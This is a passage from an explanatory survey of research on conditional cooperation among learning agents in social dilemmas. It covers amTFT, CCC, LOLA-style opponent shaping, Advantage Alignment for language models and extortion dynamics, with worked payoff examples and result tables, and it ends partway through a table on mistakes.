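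Timing is another difficulty. In earlier research on repeated Markov games, players could punish a defection in one game by playing differently in the next. Lerer and Peysakhovich's agent plays only one game with its partner, so it has to detect a defection, punish it and return to cooperation before that game ends.

### Approximate Markov tit-for-tat

Their method, *approximate Markov tit-for-tat* or amTFT, judges a move by how much the partner stands to gain from it. It works in five steps:

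1. Before deployment, train two pairs of policies by self-play. One pair trains on the sum of both players' rewards and learns to cooperate. The other trains on each player's own reward and learns to defect.
2. Start the game with the cooperative policy. After each of the partner's moves, estimate how much the partner gained by departing from the cooperative policy. This is the *debit*.
3. Add the debit to a running balance.
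4. When the balance passes a threshold, switch to the defecting policy for *k* steps. Choose *k* so that the partner loses more than α times the balance, where α is a number above 1.
5. Set the balance back to zero and return to the cooperative policy.

The debit at step *t* is

$$D_t = Q(s_t, a_t) - Q(s_t, a_t^C)$$

where $a_t$ is the partner's actual move and $a_t^C$ is the move that the cooperative policy would have made. *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the total reward the partner can expect if it makes move *a* in state *s* and both players then cooperate for the rest of the game.

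The agent estimates the partner's debit by simulation. If the partner's move matches the cooperative policy, the debit is zero. Otherwise, the agent runs two batches of simulated games from the current state. The partner starts with its actual move in one batch and with the cooperative move in the other. In both, the players cooperate afterwards. The debit is the difference between the partner's average rewards in the two batches. A partner that takes a different but equally good route to its own coin therefore has a debit of about zero.

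Running simulations during play is slow. A neural network can learn to predict *Q* instead, but small errors add up over many steps. The network also needs to be accurate in situations that cooperative players never reach, such as after one player has taken the other's coin. Lerer and Peysakhovich managed this in Coins by training the network further on a mixture of cooperative, selfish and random play, though the simulations still worked better.

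### A worked example

Suppose that in Coins each player earns 1 point every 20 steps when both cooperate, and nothing on average when both are selfish. Suppose also that the threshold is 1.5 points and α is 1.5.

| What the partner does | Debit | Balance |
|---|---|---|
| Takes an unusual but equally short route to its own coin | 0 | 0 |
| Takes one of the agent's coins | 1 | 1 |
| Takes another of the agent's coins | 1 | 2 |

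The balance is now above 1.5, so the agent has to make the partner lose more than 3 points. Each step of mutual selfishness gives the partner 0.05 points less than cooperation would, so the punishment lasts 61 steps. The partner gained 2 points from the two coins and then loses 3.05, so it would have done better not to take them.

The punishment deters the partner but doesn't compensate the agent's owner. Each stolen coin lowers the owner's score by 3 points, so two lower it by 6. The owner then misses another 3.05 points while the agent is punishing.

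A partner that stopped after one coin would also have kept its point without being punished. With a higher threshold, an estimation error is less likely to make the agent punish an innocent partner, but a dishonest partner can take more. A higher α makes cheating less attractive, but makes each mistaken punishment longer. These tradeoffs don't arise in tit-for-tat, where the agent observes exactly what its partner did.

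The two strategies also forgive differently. After a defection, tit-for-tat resumes cooperating only once its partner has cooperated. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, they then take turns exploiting each other and average 1.5 points a round instead of 2. An amTFT agent resumes cooperating when the punishment period ends, whatever its partner did during that period.

A partner that always defects can exploit this. In the example matrix, a defection earns the partner 1 extra point, and each round of mutual defection earns it 1 point less than cooperation would. With α at 1.5, the agent punishes for two rounds. Over the three rounds, the partner averages 1.67 points (3, 1 and 1), less than the 2 it would get by cooperating. But the agent averages only 0.67 (0, 1 and 1), while a selfish agent would have averaged 1. Lerer and Peysakhovich suggest raising α after each punishment,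 which would make these losses steadily rarer.

### What the theorem guarantees

Lerer and Peysakhovich prove that cooperating is the best reply to an idealised amTFT agent, which has exact policies and values and punishes any gain. Let *d*\* be the most a player can gain by a single departure from cooperation. The theorem requires that, from every state, the partner's expected return from mutual cooperation exceeds its expected return from mutual defection by more than *d*\*/γ. The partner then does best to cooperate whenever the agent is cooperating and to use the defecting policy while the agent is punishing. If they start by cooperating and nothing goes wrong, they cooperate forever.

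The proof relies on a standard result that a plan is optimal if no single departure from it, followed by a return to the plan, would increase total reward. A departure during cooperation gains at most *d*\*. Punishment begins one step later, so the loss from it, measured at that point, must exceed *d*\*/γ to outweigh the gain. The margin guarantees that a long enough punishment will achieve this. In the example matrix, *d*\* is 1 and cooperation is worth 1/(1 − γ) more than defection, so the condition holds when γ is above ½, nearly the same as for tit-for-tat.

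The theorem also rests on two assumptions about the game. One is that the partner has no better reply than the defecting policy during a punishment of any length. With a better reply, the partner could lose less than the agent has calculated. Lerer and Peysakhovich suggest that where this assumption fails, a designer could train a policy to respond to the punishment and use its results to set *k*.

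The other assumption, mentioned earlier, is that players can combine cooperative policies freely and that all of these policies divide the total in the same way. Lerer and Peysakhovich call such policies *exchangeable*. The assumption holds fairly well in Coins but not in Cleanup, where two agents may both have learned to leave the cleaning to others.

The condition on every state also excludes games with a known end, because a player that steals a coin on the last step can't lose anything afterwards. Lerer and Peysakhovich trained their agents on games of random length but tested them on games of fixed length, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover the tests.

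### Training a learner against the agent

In the tournament described earlier, amTFT did well against partners whose policies had never adapted to it. A learner that plays against amTFT repeatedly is a harder test because it might find a way to cheat. In the Coins experiment, a selfish agent trained from scratch learned to exploit a fixed team-trained partner but to cooperate with amTFT.

Lerer and Peysakhovich also trained the learner against a fixed selfish partner. The learner came to take coins of both colours, but much more slowly, because the partner reached most of them first and left it little to learn from. The amTFT agent earned more with its learner than the selfish partner did, so even an owner who cared only about their agent's points would have done better with amTFT.

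The learner was as selfish as the agents that learn to take each other's coins in self-play, but it could learn to cooperate because its partner's way of reacting stayed fixed. Garrido-Merchán illustrates this with tit-for-tat, which always copies the learner's last move. The learner therefore faces a decision problem with only two states, and a standard algorithm finds the best reply.

The evidence comes from one game. Lerer and Peysakhovich tried the same test in Pong, but their learning algorithm was unstable at the discount rate it required. A learner's failure to find a way to cheat also doesn't prove that there isn't one.

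### Watching income instead of moves

An agent using amTFT has to see its partner's moves and know the partner's rewards. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Consequentialist Conditional Cooperation in Social Dilemmas with Imperfect Information*, describe a simpler method for games where this isn't possible. Their agent, called CCC, watches only its own income. It cooperates while its average reward per step is above a threshold and defects while it is below:

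$$\text{threshold} = (1-a)\,\rho_{CC} + a\,\rho_{CD}$$

Here $\rho_{CC}$ is the agent's reward per step when both players cooperate, $\rho_{CD}$ is its reward per step when it cooperates and its partner defects, and *a* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how lenient the agent is.

In the example matrix, these rates are 2 and 0. With *a* at 0.1, the threshold is 1.8. Suppose both players cooperate for 20 rounds and then the partner starts to defect. The agent has 40 points, and its average falls to 1.90, 1.82 and 1.74 over the next three rounds, so it starts defecting in the fourth. If the partner then cooperates again, the agent gets 3 points a round for exploiting it, and after two rounds its average is back to 1.84. Peysakhovich and Lerer call this "giving flowers to apologize". If the partner keeps defecting, the agent gets only 1 point a round and never returns to cooperation.

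Because the average covers the whole game, a long history of cooperation makes the agent slower to respond to defection, a delay Axelrod warned about. After 200 cooperative rounds, the partner could defect 23 times before the average fell below 1.8. An amTFT agent with a balance of zero would respond just as quickly in round 200 as in round 20.

Peysakhovich and Lerer prove two results about the long run:

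- If the partner always cooperates, both players' average rewards approach the rate for mutual cooperation.
- If the partner's behaviour keeps the agent's average below the threshold, the partner itself can average no more than the rate for mutual defection.

A partner can still cheat a little without pushing the agent below its threshold. If the partner defects every twentieth round, the agent averages 1.9 and keeps cooperating, while the partner averages 2.05. A smaller *a* allows less cheating but makes the agent quicker to punish a partner for bad luck.

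Both results assume that average rewards settle at rates that don't depend on how the game began. In a poor fishing season, an agent's income would fall even if its partner were cooperating, and the agent would respond by defecting. Peysakhovich and Lerer suggest that if such a change affects both players equally, the agent could instead compare its income with its partner's, but it would then need to know what its partner earns.

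### Fishery

Peysakhovich and Lerer tested CCC in a game called Fishery, where two agents fish from opposite sides of a lake and can't see each other. Fish appear on one side, swim across and mature on the way. A young fish is worth 1 point to whoever catches it, and a mature one is worth 3. An agent that lets a young fish go therefore gives up 1 point and may hand its partner 3.

They trained 50 pairs of agents on each agent's own reward and 50 pairs on the sum of both agents' rewards. The first group learned to catch every fish, and the second learned to leave the young ones. In games of limited length, even a cooperative partner's fish may arrive late, so the threshold had to allow for this. They simulated many games between cooperators and found the 10th percentile of the running total at each step. This figure replaced $\rho_{CC}$ in the formula, and a cooperator's average total against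 a defector replaced $\rho_{CD}$. They set *a* at 0.05.

With these settings, an agent mostly stayed above the threshold with a cooperative partner and mostly fell below it after a short time with a selfish one. In 22 test pairings, CCC agents kept cooperating with cooperators and soon stopped letting defectors exploit them. In 1,000-step games with partners they had never trained with, CCC agents also did well with each other, and a partner gained more by cooperating than by being selfish.

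### Rare, large losses

CCC also works in games where the players can see everything, and it needs far less computation than amTFT during play. Peysakhovich and Lerer compared the two in the earlier version of Pong, then made the losses random. When a player scored, the other had a one in ten chance of losing 20 points and otherwise lost nothing, so the average loss was still 2.

The table uses the earlier tournament's three measures: SelfMatch, Safety (the score against a selfish partner, relative to a selfish agent's) and IncentC.

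| Agent | Pong: own kind | Pong: against selfish partner | Pong: partner's gain from cooperating | Risky Pong: own kind | Risky Pong: against selfish partner | Risky Pong: partner's gain from cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team-trained | 0 | −18.4 | −12.3 | −0.7 | −23.6 | −12.8 |
| Selfish | −5.9 | 0 | −18.4 | −5.8 | 0 | −22.6 |
| CCC | 0 | −4.6 | 3.3 | −0.2 | −12.2 | −5.7 |
| amTFT | −1.6 | −5.2 | 2.6 | −3.6 | −3.1 | 2.5 |

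In ordinary Pong, CCC did about as well as amTFT. In risky Pong, selfish partners exploited it badly and got more reward than they would have by cooperating. After its partner has scored six times in this game, a player still has a 53% chance of having lost nothing, in which case it can't tell from its rewards that its partner is trying to score. The first sign it gets is a loss of 20 points. These games lasted only 1,000 steps, and CCC's guarantee applies only in the long run.

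An amTFT agent calculates what a move is worth on average, so it can respond before any loss occurs. It remained safe in risky Pong, but two amTFT agents playing together averaged −3.6, closer to the −5.8 of two selfish agents than to the −0.7 of two team-trained ones. False alarms are the likely reason, since Peysakhovich and Lerer note that the agent needs many more simulations to estimate a debit when rewards vary so much.

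They describe the difference as judging outcomes versus judging intentions. Suppose a partner divides money by rolling either a fair die, which usually gives an even split, or an unfair one, which usually doesn't. If the partner chooses the fair die but the split is uneven, CCC counts that as a defection, while amTFT responds to the choice of die. In experiments with this game, people also relied heavily on the outcome.

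### More than two players

With two players, an agent can repay its partner directly, but in a larger group it may be unable to help the player who helped it. *Tackling Asymmetric and Circular Sequential Social Dilemmas with Reinforcement Learning* (Le Gléau, Lemlouma and colleagues, 2022) describes a game with four players in separate rooms. Whenever anyone collects a coin, the player whose colour matches the coin gets 2 points. If the collector is a different colour, the collector loses 1 point. In one version, the players form two pairs, and the partners in each pair can help each other. In another, the players form a circle in which each can help only the next.

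Le Gléau and colleagues compared ordinary tit-for-tat, applied to each partner separately, with a version that looks for chains of help that lead back to the agent. The scores are the group's total reward per 100 steps:

| Agents | Two pairs | Circle |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| Separate tit-for-tat for each partner | 64.1 | 5.8 |
| Tit-for-tat that follows chains | 67.1 | 65.3 |
| Always cooperate | 67.8 | 67.8 |

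In the circle, ordinary tit-for-tat fails because the player an agent helps can never return the help, so the agent stops helping. The version that follows chains keeps helping as long as help comes back around the circle.

Conditional cooperation is safe only if the agent knows who is helping whom. Le Gléau and colleagues compared agents that were given this information with agents that had to infer it from moves. Among selfish players in the circle, the informed agents scored about the same as selfish agents would have. The agents that had to infer it scored 14.1 points less per 100 steps, almost as large a loss as agents that always cooperate had. The method also needs a separate policy for each set of players that an agent might help, so the number of policies doubles with every additional player.

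### Shared reward as a component

Both amTFT and CCC include a policy trained on shared reward, which is useful because it turns a vague instruction to cooperate into a specific way of playing, including which coins to leave and when to let a fish go. The agent uses a separate rule, based on its partner's behaviour or its own income, to decide whether to keep using that policy. A defector can exploit the policy only until the agent stops using it.

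Training can be difficult when players can't see each other. In Fishery, an agent that has just eaten a young fish sees much the same thing as one that has let it swim away, although the expected total reward is very different. Peysakhovich and Lerer found that learning algorithms that try to estimate the value of each situation never learned to cooperate there, so the researchers had to use a simpler algorithm.

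The switching rule can only enforce the plan that shared reward produced, even if that plan is bad for the agent's owner. In the earlier variant where the temptation to defect is 6, the total is highest when one player exploits the other. If the plan has Row cooperate while Column defects, Row's amTFT agent records no debit, because Column is following the plan. Row's owner gets 0 every round, less than the 1 it would get from mutual defection. CCC wouldn't help either, because its threshold is based on what Row earns under the same plan.

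A designer can avoid this by training the cooperative policy on something other than the sum, such as a reward that penalises inequality, as Lerer and Peysakhovich suggest. But different owners may then choose different objectives. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) tested amTFT agents whose objectives differed in this way. In one game, two players get 4 and 1 if both choose the first option, 2 each if both choose the second, and nothing if their choices differ. An agent that aims for the highest total chooses the first option and one that aims for equality chooses the second, so both get nothing. Neither agent counts the other's choice as a defection, so neither changes its own. In a version of Coins with a similar conflict, the agents mistook some of these differences for defection and punished each other for them.

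## Can agents learn to reciprocate from their own rewards?

Designers wrote the reward-and-punishment rules in amTFT and CCC by hand. If agents could learn to reciprocate by pursuing their own payoffs, nobody would have to write such a rule, and owners wouldn't have to accept a training reward that differs from their interests. But ordinary learning rarely produces reciprocity, even in games where it would give agents higher payoffs.

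In the example matrix, cooperating earns a player more than defecting only if it raises the partner's chance of cooperating by more than 50 percentage points. One player has to start responding that strongly first, and under ordinary learning it has no incentive to. Suppose a learner's partner cooperates at random half the time. If the learner returns the partner's cooperation, it earns 1 point less than if it defected, and the partner's behaviour doesn't change for the rest of the game. The learner would benefit only later, once the partner had played enough games to learn that cooperating earns more. Zhou and colleagues point out that standard algorithms optimise the return within a single game, so they don't account for effects that appear only after the partner's next learning steps.

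Selfish learners do learn to cooperate with a partner that already reciprocates, such as tit-for-tat or amTFT. The difficulty is producing the first reciprocator.

### Rewarding agents for matching a partner

Eccles and colleagues trained two kinds of agent together. An *innovator* learns from its own payoffs alone. An *imitator* learns from its own payoffs and a penalty for being more or less kind than the innovator. They measure the kindness, or *niceness*, of an innovator's action by how much it raises the imitator's expected return:

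$$n(s_t, a_t) = Q(s_t, a_t) - V(s_t)$$

Here *V* is the return the imitator can expect given the innovator's situation, and *Q* is the return it can expect once the innovator has also chosen its action. The niceness of a whole run of play, *N*, is the sum of these values, with older actions counting for less:

$$N = \sum_{i=1}^{t} \gamma^{\,t-i}\, n(s_i, a_i)$$

The imitator's extra reward, before scaling, is $-(N_{\text{imitator}} - N_{\text{innovator}})^2$. Suppose the innovator takes one of the imitator's coins, an action with a niceness of −2, and the imitator has neither helped nor harmed the innovator. The penalty starts at 4. If γ is 0.9, the innovator's niceness fades to about −0.7 after ten steps and the penalty to about 0.5. The imitator can also remove the penalty immediately by taking one of the innovator's coins.

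An imitator must see the innovator's situation and actions, but not its rewards. It learns *Q* and *V* from its own rewards, then applies the same estimates to its own actions as if the two players had changed places. This works only if both players have the same actions, observations and payoffs. In Coins, Eccles and colleagues had to swap the colours in the innovator's view of the board to make the two roles match.

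The network's niceness estimates in Coins were sensible, averaging −0.35 for taking the partner's coin and almost zero for taking one's own. Pairs of an innovator and an imitator earned more in total than selfish pairs but fell far short of amTFT's nearly perfect cooperation. Eccles and colleagues think amTFT is easier for a partner to learn from because it switches between two very different policies.

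They also tested one innovator with four imitators in Cleanup and in Harvest, where a patch of apples never regrows once it is bare. In Cleanup, the innovator periodically went to clean the river, and several imitators joined it. Rewarding imitators only for copying the innovator's individual moves worked no better than selfish training. In Harvest, selfish agents picked apples, on average, a tenth of the way through the episode, compared with halfway through if they had picked at an even rate. Groups with imitators also began to strip the orchard as they got better at harvesting, but later learned to spare it.

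Eccles and colleagues then put several copies of a trained Cleanup innovator together, without imitators, and let them continue learning. Cleaning and total reward quickly fell. The innovator had learned to clean because the imitators made cleaning rewarding, and it went back to free-riding without them. Only the innovator had learned to cooperate from its own rewards. The imitators' owners had to accept an altered training reward, and any one owner might have done better with a selfish agent, since the other three imitators would still have influenced the innovator.

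Zhou and colleagues' agents, called Reciprocators, keep a running balance of how much the partner has helped or harmed them, minus what they have already reciprocated. Their extra reward at each step is the balance multiplied by the effect of their current action on the partner's expected return. If a partner has lowered a Reciprocator's expected return by 2 points, the balance is −2. Lowering the partner's expected return by 2 points then earns a bonus of 4 and returns the balance to zero, while raising the partner's expected return by 2 points incurs a penalty of 4. Selfish agents that learned alongside Reciprocators learned to act in ways that benefited both. In these experiments, every agent could see the others' rewards.

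Neither bonus makes an agent care about its partner in the way that shared reward does, because both can reward it for causing harm.

### Training agents that don't know whose side they are on

Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, trained agents on a mix of shared reward and their own reward. At the start of each training game, the program puts the players into random groups, and each member receives a random proportion of the other members' payoffs. Each player gets only a noisy reading of these proportions and is told how noisy it is.

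Baker's repeated Prisoner's Dilemma has the same structure as the example matrix, so cooperating in a single round is worthwhile if more than a third of an agent's reward comes from its partner's payoff. An agent with a poor reading of that share can't tell whether it is large enough. Its partner may have a better reading, in which case the partner's moves are evidence of whether the two are in the same group. The agent therefore does well to copy the partner's moves.

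Baker tested the agents in the original game, with no sharing and accurate readings. Agents trained only on their own payoffs defected, while those trained with random sharing cooperated with each other. The second group also defected more often against a player that always defects than against one that always cooperates. Even a fully selfish agent has a reason to cooperate with partners that respond this way.

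Both the variety and the uncertainty mattered. With more uncertainty in training, agents learned to reciprocate sooner. When group members shared rewards equally and had accurate readings, reciprocity never emerged. An agent that knows it has the same goal as its partner has nothing to learn from watching whether the partner cooperates.

Some of the agents learned to use reputations. In a three-player version, two players met each round while the third watched. Baker kept an agent out until the last round, then paired it with a player it had only observed. The agent usually defected if that player had always defected and cooperated if that player had always cooperated. Agents passed a harder test, in which they had to distinguish an old partner from a defector, only if training included many games against earlier versions of the agents.

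Reciprocity within a group can harm those outside it. In Oasis, three agents compete for food that can keep only two of them alive, and they can attack one another. With random sharing in training, a single agent suffered up to 90% of the deaths in an episode, because the other two had formed an alliance and mostly kept it away from the food. The agents needed millions of episodes to learn this, and agents trained in fixed teams of two against one still controlled the food more reliably.

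Baker's method therefore uses concern for others as a training tool. The designer has to control every player's reward during training, but the trained agent can act solely for its owner and needs to observe only its partners' actions.

### Shaping what a partner learns

Foerster and colleagues took a different approach in 2017 with LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness). Each agent keeps its own reward, but it updates its policy to raise its return after the partner's next learning step, rather than against the partner's current policy as an ordinary learner would. This is the origin of *opponent shaping*, learning that takes account of how one's own behaviour changes what a partner will learn.

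Let θ¹ and θ² be the numbers that define the two policies, and let V¹ and V² be the two players' expected returns. LOLA predicts that the partner will change its policy by $\Delta\theta^2 = \eta\,\nabla_{\theta^2} V^2$, a small step in whatever direction raises the partner's own return. It then maximises

$$V^1(\theta^1, \theta^2 + \Delta\theta^2) \approx V^1(\theta^1, \theta^2) + (\Delta\theta^2)^{\top}\,\nabla_{\theta^2} V^1(\theta^1, \theta^2)$$

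The second term multiplies how the partner will change by how much that change benefits the agent. Since the partner's learning step depends on θ¹, the agent can alter it. In the example matrix, suppose the agent is 40 percentage points more likely to cooperate after the partner cooperates than after it defects, and then raises that gap to 60 points. The gap now exceeds the 50-point threshold, so the partner gets more reward from cooperating than from defecting, and its learning changes direction. A LOLA agent's update takes this effect into account, while an ordinary learner's does not.

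Foerster and colleagues did 50 training runs of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player −1 per round and mutual defection −2. Pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 and learned tit-for-tat 81% of the time, while ordinary pairs averaged −1.98. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a retrospective on unexpected results in AI, it surprised the researchers that tit-for-tat appeared.

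Unlike shared reward, LOLA could also appeal to an owner acting alone, at least in this game:

| Owner's choice | Partner learns ordinarily | Partner uses LOLA |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary learning** | −1.99 | −1.54 |
| **LOLA** | −1.28 | −1.04 |

An owner gets more by choosing LOLA, whatever the other owner does. When a LOLA agent plays an ordinary learner, it takes part of its gain from that partner, getting −1.28 to the partner's −1.54. The partner still does better than it would against another ordinary learner.

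These figures depend on each agent being able to read the exact parameters of its partner's policy, which a rival owner would be unlikely to allow. In Coins, LOLA agents with this access collected coins of their own colour about 80% of the time. When they had to estimate the partner's policy from its moves, the figure fell to about 60%, not far above the 50% expected from agents that ignore colour.

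Later methods addressed other weaknesses. *COLA* (2022) addresses an inconsistency in LOLA, where each agent assumes that its partner is an ordinary learner even when the partner also uses LOLA. According to *LOQA* (2024), *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) introduces a version whose ideal form doesn't depend on how a policy is written as numbers. LOQA agents try to influence their partner's estimates of each action's value. M-FOS (2022) needs no model of the partner, but Zhou and colleagues object that it has to restart the partner's training repeatedly to discover how the partner learns.

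### Advantage Alignment in language models

LOLA's computation grows with the square of the number of parameters in a policy, which rules it out for language models. Piche and colleagues therefore adapted Advantage Alignment, a later form of opponent shaping that needs only a small change to the standard learning rule.

An action's *advantage* is how much more return it brings than the player would usually get in the same situation. Standard training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Advantage Alignment replaces the agent's advantage at step *t* with

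$$A^1_t + \beta\gamma\, A^2_t \sum_{k<t} \gamma^{\,t-k} A^1_k$$

- $A^1_t$ is the agent's own advantage, as in ordinary learning.
- $A^2_t$ is the partner's advantage at the same step, which shows whether the agent's action was good or bad for the partner.
- The sum adds up the agent's advantages so far, with recent ones counting most. It is positive if things have been going well for the agent and negative if they have been going badly.
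- β sets the strength of the extra term. With β at zero, the rule is ordinary selfish learning.

The extra term therefore favours actions that help the partner when the agent has been doing well, and actions that hurt the partner when the agent has been doing badly. The derivation assumes that the partner tends to choose the actions it expects to bring the most reward, so the agent can encourage or discourage one of the partner's actions by changing what follows it.

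The example matrix shows how this leads to tit-for-tat. Suppose both players still move at random, so each averages 1.5 points, and take β as 2 and γ as 0.9. Cooperating in the second round has an advantage of −0.5 for the agent and +1 for its partner. The first round determines the rest:

| First round | Agent's advantage in first round | Extra term for cooperating in second | Total for cooperating |
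|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.31 |
| Only the partner cooperates | 1.5 | 2.43 | 1.93 |
| Only the agent cooperates | −1.5 | −2.43 | −2.93 |
| Both defect | −0.5 | −0.81 | −1.31 |

The agent learns to cooperate after its partner cooperates and to defect after its partner defects. If β were below about 1.2, it would learn to defect even after mutual cooperation. Piche and colleagues used the smallest β that reliably moved each game away from greedy play. If β is too large, an agent can increase the extra term by producing bad results for itself.

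The agent's reward remains its own payoff, and the partner's results enter only through the learning rule. This differs less from the Reciprocators' bonus than it seems, since that bonus also multiplies how the partner has affected the agent by how the agent's action affects the partner. In both cases, unlike under a shared reward, any help the agent gives depends on how it has been doing.

During training, the algorithm needs the partner's rewards to compute the partner's advantages. Piche and colleagues could provide those rewards because they trained all the players. After training, the agent receives only its own observations.

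Two other changes turned out to be necessary. Agents played half their training games against stored earlier versions of themselves. And to calculate advantages, Piche and colleagues compared games with the same random draws, so that differences in return came from the players' choices and not from luck. They removed each component in turn, with three training runs per version. The table shows average rewards per round in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the game of dividing hats, books and balls, and the coin-splitting game Trust-and-Split:

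| Training | Prisoner's Dilemma | Hats, books and balls | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| Without earlier versions | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
| Without matched random draws | 2.96 | 108.3 | 27.0 |
| Without the extra term | 1.0 | 83.5 | 29.0 |
| *Two greedy players* | *1* | *82.5* | *27.5* |

Without the extra term, every run became greedy in all three games. So practice against earlier versions wasn't enough by itself to produce reciprocity.

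### Can a selfish learner find a weakness?

A selfish model learned to cooperate when it trained against Piche and colleagues' finished agents in Trust-and-Split. Over eight runs, it never found a way to earn more by exploiting them. In one sample game between trained agents, Bob claimed too many coins, Alice responded greedily in round 7, and she returned to cooperation in round 9 after Bob had done so.

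The same kind of learner did exploit GPT-OSS-120B, whose limited reasoning covered the arithmetic of the split but not the possibility that the other player was lying about which hand wins. In a single run against GPT-5 nano, the learner began to gain an advantage after about 150 training steps.

The larger models had never trained on this game and were using low reasoning effort, so the comparison reflects preparation more than size. One learner's failure also doesn't prove that the trained agents have no weakness. Piche and colleagues acknowledge that they tested for robustness but have no worst-case guarantee.

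The agents pursue their own payoffs, so they don't always cooperate with partners that would let them take more. In the game with hats, books and balls, they averaged 134 points against unconditional cooperators, while the cooperators averaged 102.7. Part of this gap comes from runs in which training failed. If two of the eight agents claimed everything, the other six averaged about 131 points and their partners about 114. Two unconditional cooperators playing each other would have averaged about 128 each.

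The training curves show that one of eight runs was unstable in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and that two runs in each of the other games either kept playing greedily or ended up doing so. In the failed runs, the probabilities the model assigned to its own words during play stopped matching those used in training. The updates became unreliable, and the model began to break the required answer format. With the same settings, all three runs of another model, Olmo 3 7B, broke down into malformed text.

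An owner could detect a greedy agent by letting it play against a copy of itself, and then train a replacement. Each run of Trust-and-Split took about 48 hours on one high-end processor. Prompting an untrained model to play tit-for-tat takes less computing, but so far it is not a substitute for training. It worked in the Prisoner's Dilemma but failed to produce robust cooperation in the other two games.

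### From adaptation to extortion to cooperation

Weis and colleagues also removed the special learning rule. Their agents used standard reinforcement learning on their own payoffs and received no information about a partner's rewards, policy or way of learning. The outcome depended on which partners the agents trained with.

The agents played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma of 100 rounds, with each payoff 1 lower than in the example. Half of each agent's games were against another learning agent, and half were against fixed strategies. Each fixed strategy had five randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible results of the previous round. The agents were sequence models, neural networks that can use the whole history of the game so far. They were not told which kind of partner they had.

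Two learning algorithms led to cooperation in this setting. One was A2C, a standard method. The other trains a network to predict upcoming moves and rewards, simulates 15 rounds ahead, and favours the moves that do best. Weis and colleagues then reproduced the process in stages to find out why it worked.

An agent was first trained only against the random fixed strategies. It learned to identify the kind of strategy it was facing during a game and switch to the best response, which meant cooperating with tit-for-tat and defecting against a player that never reacts. This is a kind of learning that happens within the game, while the network's weights stay the same.

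**Extortion.** Next, they froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to exploit its partner's willingness to adapt. Suppose a player in the example matrix cooperates 60% of the time after its partner cooperates and never after its partner defects. A partner that always cooperates averages 1.2 points, slightly more than the 1 it would get by always defecting, so it does best by cooperating. The extortioner averages 2.4. In the experiment, where mutual cooperation gives 1 and mutual defection 0, the new agents averaged about 0.9 with the predictive algorithm and 1.25 with A2C.

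**Mutual extortion.** Finally, they trained two extortioners against each other. Two players that follow the 60% rule soon fall into mutual defection, because neither ever cooperates after a defection. Each would do better by giving in, and each pressures the other to give in. The agents became more cooperative during each game, and training then reinforced the change. They reached cooperation with the predictive algorithm, while with A2C they moved towards it at first, but some pairs later collapsed into defection.

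In the mixed training, all of this happens at once. The fixed strategies force the agents to stay adaptable, which leaves them open to pressure from other learners.

Weis and colleagues tested this explanation by removing parts of the setup. Agents that trained only against another learner defected because they never needed to adapt to different partners. Agents also defected when they still met the fixed strategies but were told at the start what they were facing. They received the exact probabilities of a fixed strategy or a label for another learner, so they no longer had to infer anything from the partner's moves. Information about a partner can therefore prevent cooperation from developing, although evidence about a partner's goals can support it in other settings.

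The same mechanism helps explain the older methods. In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) trained agents that could remember many games with the same partner and so observe how it learned. These agents extorted ordinary learners, but they cooperated with each other if they had trained with both ordinary learners and agents like themselves. When they trained only with each other, they kept defecting.

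Meulemans and colleagues also found that LOLA agents learn to cooperate only if they don't simulate too many learning steps. Each agent simulates its partner taking ordinary learning steps, starting from the partner's actual policy. The simulated partner still resists extortion after a few steps, much as the real one does, but after many steps it has become easy to extort. Both agents then learn to extort and do badly.

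The agents' rewards in these experiments never include concern for others. But the designer still chooses the training partners, and cooperation depends on that choice. Weis and colleagues also studied only small networks in one two-player game, where cooperation is a single move.

### Estimating a partner's payoff from one's own

*Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026) returns to the idea of an agent that considers its partner's payoff, but here the agent cannot see that payoff. The agent learns what each pair of moves is worth to itself and predicts how its partner will respond to each of its own moves. It then estimates the partner's payoff as what it would receive itself if the two swapped places.

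Suppose an agent in the example matrix expects its partner to defect whatever it does. If the agent cooperates, it gets 0 and estimates that its partner gets 3, because it would itself get 3 by defecting against a cooperator. If it defects, both get 1. An agent that adds the two payoffs prefers to cooperate, as it would under shared reward.

This agent also has the same weakness. In a Prisoner's Dilemma where mutual cooperation gives each player 3 points and mutual defection gives each 1, it averaged 0.7 points against a selfish learner, which got 3.7. The agent's owner would have done slightly better with mutual defection.

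Morri and colleagues therefore give the agent a second, hostile policy, which subtracts the partner's estimated payoff instead of adding it. The agent keeps a running total of how much worse off its partner's moves have left it than a cooperative partner's would have. When the total passes a threshold, the agent uses the hostile policy for a fixed number of steps. It learns both policies from its own rewards, but the rule for switching is still written by hand, as in amTFT.

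With this rule, the agent and a selfish learner together averaged 5.99 of a possible 6 points, compared with 2 for two selfish learners. The result was the same whether the agent had trained beforehand or was still learning its two policies. The agent must be able to see its partner's moves, and both players must have the same choices and rank the outcomes similarly, though their payoffs can differ in size.

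Morri and colleagues also report that pairs of their always-cooperative agents reached the highest total in this game, but QMIX, an algorithm that trains on the summed reward, did not. With these payoffs, summing the rewards makes cooperation the dominant strategy, so QMIX's failure must come from how it learns and not from the incentives.

Punishment was less useful in a two-player version of Cleanup. The switching agent reached a total of 16 alongside a selfish learner, compared with 18 for the always-cooperative agent and 14 for a second selfish learner. The results varied too much over five runs for this ranking to be certain. But the switching agent punished its partner by zapping it, which froze the partner for several steps and kept it from cleaning the river.

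## Where does conditional cooperation fail?

To deter defection, a conditional cooperator has to recognise it, meet the defector again and be able to respond without also hurting everyone else. Both sides also have to mean the same thing by cooperation.

### Mistakes

One mistake can stop two tit-for-tat players from cooperating for a long time. Suppose they are playing the example matrix and Row defects by accident in the second round:

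| Round | Row | Column | Payoffs |
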